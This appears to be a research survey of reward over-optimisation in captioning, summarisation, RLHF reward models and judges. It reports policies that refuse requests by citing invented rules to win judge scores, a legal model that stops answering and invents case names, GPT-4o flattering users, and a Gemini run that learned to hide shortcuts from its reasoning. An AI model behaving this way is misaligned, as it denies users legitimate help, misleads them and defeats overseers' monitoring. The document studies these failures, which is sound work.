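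Contradicted sentences were most common in the middle of captions, where captioners add fine detail about colours, small objects and positions. Generic sentences made up about 10% of the first quarter of captions and 28% of the last quarter. Three of the six captioners contradicted the reference less often at the end of a caption than at the beginning. They seem to have run out of things to describe and ended with remarks about the atmosphere. The generic category can also include true details that the human description omits. However, two volunteers checked about 100 generic sentences from the ends of one captioner's captions and classed 88% as filler.

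An obvious remedy is to pay more for detail the later it comes. The researchers tried this and compared it with their own method, PAGER, which gives separate treatment to the middle and the end. PAGER rewards supported fine detail in the middle two quarters and penalises generic sentences in the last one. Both versions also reward covering the reference's claims and penalise contradicting them. The figures below are percentages of the sentences in the last quarter, for captioners built on Qwen3-VL-4B:

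| Training | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.0 | 29.8 | 41.2 |
| Reward for detail rises towards the end | 40.2 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| PAGER | 43.6 | 23.5 | 32.9 |

Rewarding late detail more heavily removed the most filler but barely changed the share of contradicted sentences from the base model, while PAGER reduced it by about six percentage points. Hu and colleagues conclude that rewarding late detail alone encourages unsupported claims. The table supports this conclusion when the comparison is with PAGER, but not when it is with the base model, whose captions were no more accurate at the end.

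While developing the reward, the researchers found that training on coverage alone made the captioner repeat or reword important details. They added a length penalty, but a fixed limit shortened the descriptions of complicated images too much, so the final version allows 512 characters plus 100 for each claim in the reference. PAGER's captions are still long, and judging by the number of facts they contain, much of the additional text adds nothing new. On the IIW-400 benchmark, they average 412 tokens, against 257 for the base model, while the number of facts per 100 tokens falls from 5.46 to 3.43. Multiplying these figures gives about 14 facts per caption for both models. On another benchmark, DOCCI, PAGER's captions are 85% longer but contain only about 16% more facts.

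A length term can also stop outright repetition. In *AVoCaDO*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a captioner for videos with sound, using the sum of three rewards: covering a checklist of events, reporting dialogue accurately, and length. The length term is 1 up to 2,048 and falls linearly to 0 at 4,096. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the term cancels out when no caption in a group exceeds 2,048. It affects training only when a caption runs longer than that, as happens when a model gets stuck repeating itself.

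Adding the term reduced the share of captions that collapsed into repetition from 3.9% to 0.4% on one test set and from 4.9% to 1.0% on another. The other scores stayed level or improved slightly. After imitation training, 3.5% and 5.1% of captions already had this fault, so over-optimisation had not caused it. Still, a very simple rule greatly reduced a fault that the more elaborate rewards for events and dialogue had left almost unchanged.

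### Model judges as the second measure

The older captioning experiments could check one formula against another. With detailed captions, the reward and the second measure usually both depend on language models, which may miss the same errors.

Judges seem to be most reliable on narrow questions. In the PAGER experiments, Qwen3-8B classified captions as supporting, contradicting or omitting a given claim. Over 347 classifications, its agreement with human labels was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators, who were the paper's authors, agreed with each other at 0.94.

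A judge with high agreement on existing captions may still become unreliable when used as a reward, as the learned captioning metrics did. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not used in training. According to the training judge, PAGER raised the supported share of the last quarter by 14.6 points and lowered the contradicted share by 6.3 points. According to DeepSeek-V3.2, the changes were 12.8 and 4.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore appears under both judges. The difference could reflect some exploitation of the training judge's quirks, or just noise.

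Scores that depend on broader judgements vary far more. CapRL-3B ranked below its base model on CapArena in one laboratory's tests and above it in another's. On DREAM-1K, Gao and colleagues report a precision of 29.5 for the largest Qwen3-VL model, while Yang and colleagues report 89.5. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write denser references and also gave credit for plausible details that the references did not mention. Recall was almost the same, at 40.8 and 39.5. A precision score from such a benchmark is meaningful only when compared with others from the same set-up.

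Researchers also tend to choose benchmarks that resemble their rewards, and each method does best on those benchmarks. CapRL leads on tests where a model answers questions from captions. PAGER leads on the positional measures its reward was built from, but CapRL-trained captions beat it on DCScore. Ye and colleagues turned their reward into a new metric, b-CapScore, the harmonic mean of its three terms. Their 3-billion-parameter captioner scores highest on it, with 49.3 against 47.4 for CapRL-3B and 46.2 for the base model. They used a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, than in training, and the metric's ranking of existing captioners agrees closely with people's, but it still favours the same qualities as their reward.

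Their case for balance rests on other metrics. The main version of BalCapRL, with a lower weight on precision, also improved on the base model on all three outside benchmarks, reaching 50.8 on DCScore, 75.0 on CaptionQA and −3.8 on CapArena. DCScore is close to their precision and recall terms, so a gain there is weaker evidence than a gain on a benchmark that resembles another method's reward. CaptionQA and CapArena are less close to those terms, though the paper reports that BalCapRL clearly loses to CapRL-3B on CaptionQA.

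Researchers can also test captions indirectly, by training other models on them. Yang and colleagues did this with new captions that a CapRL-trained model wrote for existing image collections. With the same images, average scores on 12 vision benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 58.7 for one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 for another. The captions are evidently useful as training data, but the scores are little evidence of how well they read, because a model can learn from a tedious list that would put off a person.

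Evidence from human readers is scarce. In the PAGER study, five volunteers ranked three anonymous captions for each of 100 images. They put PAGER first in 77.8% of cases, a CapRL-trained captioner in 18.2% and a captioner trained only by imitation in 4.0%. PAGER therefore received 81% of the first-place votes that went to either it or CapRL, whereas a model judge on IIW-400 preferred PAGER's caption to CapRL's in 92% of the comparisons that were not ties (89 of 97). The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the authors, and because the base model was not among the choices, the study cannot show whether reinforcement learning made the captions better or worse for readers.

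## Summaries and the curve of proxy and true reward

Research on summarisation relies more on human ratings. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser to maximise ROUGE alone. Its ROUGE scores rose, but readers' ratings of its prose fell from 6.8 to 4.2 out of 10. Later researchers replaced ROUGE with a learned reward model and increased the optimisation in measured steps to plot how true quality rises and then falls.

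### ROUGE against human readers

The Salesforce group used CNN and Daily Mail articles averaging 632 tokens, with reference summaries averaging 53. After imitation learning, they trained the model with SCST, using ROUGE-L as the only reward. For 100 test articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance (how well it captured the important parts), without knowing which model had written it.

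| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

All three ROUGE scores rose in the model that readers liked least. The abstract reports that model's score of 41.16 as the main result and also says that human raters found higher quality, but the raters preferred the mixed model. A later paper, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read.

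Most of the damage was at the end of the summaries. One example, about the racing driver Jenson Button, opens with two good sentences taken from the article. It then falsely says that he finished ahead of a rival in a race he never started, and continues "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The last two sentences are "In" and "And". This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a stray "in" or "and" can extend a match even if it isn't part of a sentence.

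A test-time rule stopped the summariser from writing any three-word sequence twice, so it could not loop as the captioners did. But with ROUGE-2 as the reward, its summaries nearly always reached the maximum length and often ended abruptly. This fits the low BLEU scores of the headlines written by the model that Ranzato and colleagues trained on ROUGE-2.

The remedy was to keep imitating human summaries during reinforcement learning, by minimising

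L = γ × L(reinforcement) + (1 − γ) × L(imitation)

with γ = 0.9984. The weight on imitation looks negligible, but γ also compensates for the different scales of the two losses. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) offers an explanation for why this helps: a model trained on ROUGE alone may lose what it learned about language from imitation.

The mixed model kept 1.4 of the 3.6 ROUGE-L points that the ROUGE-only model gained over imitation. On New York Times articles, mixing lowered the score only slightly, from 43.27 to 43.10, though nobody rated those summaries. The mixed model's readability score was much higher than the ROUGE-only model's but only 0.28 points higher than the imitation model's, and Paulus and colleagues report no significance test.

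### A reward learned from human choices

At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replaced ROUGE with a reward model. Labellers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries, and the final dataset contains 64,832 such choices. For a post x with preferred summary y₁ and rejected summary y₂, the reward model r minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

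where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred summary's score rises above the other's. The group then trained a summariser on this reward with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, and added a KL penalty.

Moderate optimisation against the reward model worked well. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. Correcting for length lowers the preference rate by about 5 points, so longer summaries explain part of the gain.

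To test how far a reward model could be optimised, the researchers trained policies against an earlier version, built from about 47,000 comparisons, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

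The group's final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting models, while its example of a heavily over-optimised policy had a divergence of 250. In a 48-token summary, the longest this task allows, a divergence of 18 means that each token is on average about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the starting model, compared with about 180 times for a divergence of 250. A policy that far from its starting model writes text that the starting model would almost never have produced.

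### Best-of-n sampling

Researchers can also apply optimisation pressure without training. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n texts for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

The KL divergence of this procedure has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the model's texts that score lower than a given text. For a text drawn at random, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n texts, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

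KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This assumes that no two texts tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. The formula gives 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare ROUGE with their reward models, choosing among up to 2,048 summaries per post. Human preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower rate, with ROUGE than with a reward model. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' choices in about 57% of comparisons between the imitation models' summaries, but in only about 50% of those between the trained model's summaries, which is no better than chance.

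### A large model in place of the labellers

Tracing the full curve with human labellers is expensive, because every point needs many fresh judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by having a large reward model play the part of the people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. This is the gold model.
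2. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation.
4. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, by PPO or by best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold score along the way.

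They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold score to a standard deviation of one. They used a KL penalty in only one experiment.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The paper illustrates the fall with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" from 10 answers (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48), but selected a description of a tornado from 100 (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Scores for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

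### The two laws and their peaks

The average gold score R follows a simple curve when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The best fits were

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling;
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the gain from optimisation, and β how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

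Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling, α − 2βd = 0, so the gold score is highest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With illustrative coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and an n of about 147:

| n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
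| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first eight samples bring 80% of the possible gain. After its peak, the gold score falls slowly as the number of samples, n, increases, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. The score would not return to zero until n reached about 24 million.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, with a KL divergence of 7.4 and a gold score of 1.36. The peak is hard to predict because its position depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to a KL of 20. In the best-of-n example, the same proportional change moves the peak only from 4 to 6.25.

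Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. They found the law for reinforcement learning by trying several formulas. It probably fails for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Reinforcement learning generally needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so a given KL value does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The two methods' gold scores look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human labellers, who judged best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward to be about equally good, although the PPO policies were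 further from the starting model.

Gao and colleagues suggest that different kinds of error lie behind the two coefficients. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting texts with high proxy scores partly selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. An imperfect proxy does not always produce a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant and so ranks every text correctly.

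### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, with the policy and the data held fixed. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so β alone accounted for the benefit of a larger proxy.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Collecting more data reduced the loss more than repeating the same data. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reported a similar result with PPO and a different gold model. A proxy trained on a smaller dataset was less accurate, and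 over-optimisation began earlier.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it performed better to begin with. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

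The KL penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, and the penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. It also raised the proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

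The law also gives an estimate of what a developer gains by collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during training. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is βd log k. It comes entirely from reducing the over-optimisation term, since the α term is unchanged. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the gain it predicts grows without limit.

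### Errors in the gold score

The experiment measures how training on a proxy departs from the gold model, but it cannot measure how the gold model departs from people's judgments. The riddle is an example of the latter. From 30,000 answers, the proxy selected one about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score is 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the correct answer, a sponge, so the wrong answer counts as an improvement by this measure.

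Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the proxy and gold models may share errors that people would not make, in which case the gold score understates the damage. Their labels were also free of noise, whereas human labellers often disagree. The best evidence that the curve's general shape is real is the earlier experiment with Reddit summaries, where people judged the text and their preference for it also rose and then fell.

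Later studies have found similar patterns with other gold standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, as the true score. The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

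*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models, each used to select from up to 405 answers. The answers selected with the standard model had the highest proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores, so a developer who chose a reward model by how much its own score rose would have picked the worst one.

### How much preference data allows

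The 2022 experiments found that more comparisons help, but no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In a simplified model, the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and carries no information about any others, so no training method can achieve an expected gain above about σ√(2 log 2M), or somewhat less if only some of the responses suit a given prompt. Separately, a policy that moves no further than K can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, and a suitable procedure provably comes within a constant factor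 of it.

To test how the results depend on M, the number of comparisons, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. √log M fit significantly better than log M only for the two larger proxies. The finding that returns diminish very quickly is therefore more certain than the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

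The result also suggests that the KL limit should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3. The law describes the height of the peak but not the decline beyond it. Aouad and colleagues tested it by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, and have not yet tested it with trained policies or human preferences.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

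Some newer reward models are language models that write their verdict as text and can first reason about the two answers they are comparing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether this reasoning makes a better reward. The gold model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had learned to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and was right on 79% of new pairs. It labelled stories for training smaller judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges reasoned before answering, and others only answered.

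The researchers then used each judge to train policies to write stories. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the update made the chosen story more probable relative to the other. The researchers rated the policies by Elo, a score computed from wins in pairwise comparisons, and the gold model picked the winner of each comparison.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on fixed pairs of human stories more often than the answer-only judges did at every size, but they usually did worse as rewards. Policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, although in three of them the difference could be due to chance. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and the final step, an average of 130 points compared with 60.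 Training a judge for longer could also make it a worse reward. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version produced the better policy.

These results extend *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which found that a reward model's accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the policy trained on it. They also match what happened with learned captioning metrics, whose agreement with people on existing captions was a poor predictor of their effects in training.

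Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Policy size mattered more than in the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, a middle-sized one at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the 460-step run. The two studies are hard to compare on this point because Gao and colleagues located peaks by KL divergence rather than training step and used a different training method.

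Stories with a high gold rating could still be repetitive. In one run with an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the best-rated point in training shared the same opening line. The advantage of answer-only judges may also be partly an artefact of the gold model, which was itself an answer-only judge from the same family. When a larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the answer-only run in 42 of them, close to an even split.

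Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, reached the opposite ranking. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before scoring, as the gold model, and trained policies with GRPO on general instructions. With judges that did not reason, the training reward kept rising while the gold score began to fall, as in 2022. With reasoning judges, the gold score rose to a high level. These judges had first learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning, and this step was essential. In both studies, the judges that worked more like the gold model did better, which may explain the conflicting results.

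The policies in the second study earned high gold scores without giving good answers. They had learned to refuse requests by citing invented rules and to add a note approving of the refusal. The gold model scored these replies highly even though its instructions included a rule meant to guard against outputs written to win points. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model and the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark. There, an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

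## Legal answers, flattery and hidden shortcuts in language models

Even a reward calculated by a formula, without a language model as judge, can favour evasive answers. In 2026, two researchers trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions using a formula that rewarded citations, jargon and length. After training, nine in ten of its responses contained no answer. The researchers published the formula and tested the model on the same questions before and after training, so outsiders can trace much of what happened. The evidence for two other cases comes from companies' accounts of their own models. OpenAI explained why a ChatGPT update flattered users but published no measurements. Google gave a few figures from a training run in which a model's responses stopped including mentions of many of its shortcuts.

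### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 16 sets of questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward for a response y was

r(y) = 1.0 × c(y) + 0.7 × j(y) + 0.3 × w(y)

where c, j and w are standardised counts of citations, jargon terms and words. To standardise a count, the researchers subtracted its average in 24 responses from the untrained model, divided by the standard deviation, and limited the result to between −3 and 3. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right, or whether there is one.

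They trained the model with GRPO for 476 steps, sampling eight responses per question, and then tested it on 320 new questions:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with an answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when it answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
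| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

In the first row, a missing answer counts as wrong. The number of correct answers fell from 160 to 23, and the missing answers account for the whole drop. The model gave about 35 answers after training, too few to show whether it had become better or worse at law. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right. Its accuracy before training was also close to chance, so the experiment could hardly have detected a loss of legal reasoning.

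Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, reaching zero on nine. It held up best on questions about consumer contracts, where it fell from 0.60 to 0.35. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the model gained less from leaving out the answer on these questions because the prompts already contain dense legal language. But the model also answered 45% of the time on the overruling task, so contract language is probably not the whole explanation.

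### Abstention or lack of space

In the one printed example, the untrained model answered a contract question with only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words about a clause on unenforceable provisions and never answered the question. Neither response contains a citation or a jargon term, so their rewards differ only because of length. The length term reaches its maximum at about 308 words, and the untrained model averaged 108 words, which implies a standard deviation of about 67 words. The longer response's reward was therefore about 0.9 higher (0.3 × 201/67).

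Sahoo and Shenk call this behaviour strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under their reward. The proof assumes that a response can be just as long and contain as many citations without a final answer as with one. Both versions then earn the same reward, so never answering earns more only because some of the responses that do answer are short. The formula therefore favours long responses, whether or not they end in an answer.

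A length limit may explain why the answers disappeared. The model could write at most 256 tokens, both in training and in the tests. Its responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5, 250 over the second half of training, and exactly 256 at the end. Since the prompt asked for the answer last, the limit would often have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of space. They have not tested the same model with a higher limit, which would settle the question.

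Most of the extra reward, however, must have come from citations and jargon, which also take up space. By the formula, 86 more words add only about 0.4, while the smoothed reward rose by about 2.2 during training. Capping the length term might therefore not be enough to bring the answers back. Sahoo and Shenk also propose asking for the answer first, penalising missing answers and rewarding correct ones, but they tested none of these changes.

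### Falling accuracy at a small KL divergence

The damage began early. Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on the set of 84 questions at three points in the first tenth of training:

| Step | KL divergence | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Accuracy fell by a third while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. The final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues had divergences of 14 and 18, yet people liked their summaries.

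The two sets of figures are probably on different scales. A divergence of 0.00725 between whole responses would be too small to explain the fall. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between two policies by at most

√(KL / 2)

which is 0.06 here. Accuracy at step 45 could then be at most 6 percentage points below the untrained model's. Allowing for the small shift that had already taken place by step 15, the largest possible fall between the two checkpoints is about 8 points, and the measured fall was 17.

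Sahoo and Shenk do not specify how they calculated the divergence, but GRPO normally computes it token by token and averages the results. If they did the same, a 150-token response would have a total divergence of about 1.1. Sampling seven responses and keeping the best produces roughly the same divergence. Always keeping the one with the most citations, jargon and words could plausibly leave many more answers unfinished.

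Chance may also have contributed to the early fall from 42 correct answers to 28, for which a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The later collapse confirms the direction, but the size of the early fall is uncertain. Sahoo and Shenk do not report how many responses contained an answer at these three points, so the model may have given more wrong answers, fewer answers, or both.

Even on the larger scale, KL divergence would have been a poor warning sign. If a model includes an answer with probability p before training and q afterwards, the divergence between its responses must be at least

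q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.900 and q = 0.109, this comes to 1.7, or about 0.007 per token over a 250-token response, almost exactly the value logged at step 45. A model could therefore lose nearly all its answers at a divergence that looks negligible. The summarisers moved much further and improved, so no single divergence threshold would have separated the two cases.

The run included a KL penalty with β = 0.02. At step 45 the penalty added only about 0.00015 to the training loss, while typical advantages are around 1, so it can have done little to constrain the model.

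### Diagnostics that failed

Sahoo and Shenk tracked several other scores during and after training. One, which they call the true reward, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed close to zero throughout. On the 320 questions, it averaged 0.10 before training, because right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and 0.03 afterwards, because the model gave hardly any answers. The collapse was immediately visible in both accuracy over all questions and the share of responses with an answer.

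Sahoo and Shenk also designed a Confidence Theater Score, which measures from 0 to 1 how much a response looks like a lawyer's work. It rose from 0.836 to 0.982. But the score uses the same three features as the reward, and in practice depends almost entirely on length. Once most responses had reached the token limit, their scores were nearly the same and no longer helped distinguish good responses from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic has to be independent of the reward it is meant to check.

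A check on the citations was too lenient, because a case name passed if each party's name had at least three characters. A program found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, and all of them passed. Five were "Boxx v. Long", and another, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program also shortened names, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably a genuine reference to *International Shoe v. Washington*. Nobody looked the cases up in a database, so the number of invented ones is unknown.

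The study covers one model, one training run and one set of weights. It includes no runs with a reward term removed, so it cannot show whether rewarding citations, jargon or length caused most of the damage. Sahoo and Shenk also chose the reward to demonstrate a failure. Their results explain how a model can stop giving answers under such a reward, but are little evidence of how often this happens to developers trying to build a useful legal assistant.

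### User ratings in the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the causes a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

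OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses.

An invented example illustrates how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model samples two replies:

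| Reply | Primary signal | User rating |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training on the primary signal alone reinforces the candid reply. If the user rating is added with weight v, the candid reply totals 0.8 + 0.3v and the flattering reply totals 0.5 + 0.9v. The flattering reply therefore scores higher once v is greater than 0.5, even though the primary signal still favours the candid reply by the same margin.

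OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI thinks each change may have played a part, although each had looked beneficial on its own. The company often tests changes separately before combining them, which can miss harm that only the combination causes. An ablation that changes one reward term at a time has the same limitation.

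Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured flattery. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The metrics in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A good result was weak evidence of quality because flattery could have produced it. The captioners trained on CLIP similarity had a similar advantage when the retrieval test also used CLIP.

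Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable metrics and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI discovered the problem by monitoring the released model and users' comments about it for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

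OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is plausible because someone may enjoy praise for a bad plan and regret it only after their rating has entered the training data. OpenAI's account shows that the tests missed a serious change in behaviour. But OpenAI released neither a measurement of flattery before and after the update nor a version trained without the new signal, so it is still unknown how much of that change the ratings caused.

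### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning to look for shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. However, if the reasoning itself affects the reward, training may teach the model to stop mentioning a shortcut while still using it.

Google described an example in October 2026. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards. Over the course of training:

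- terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%;
- features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

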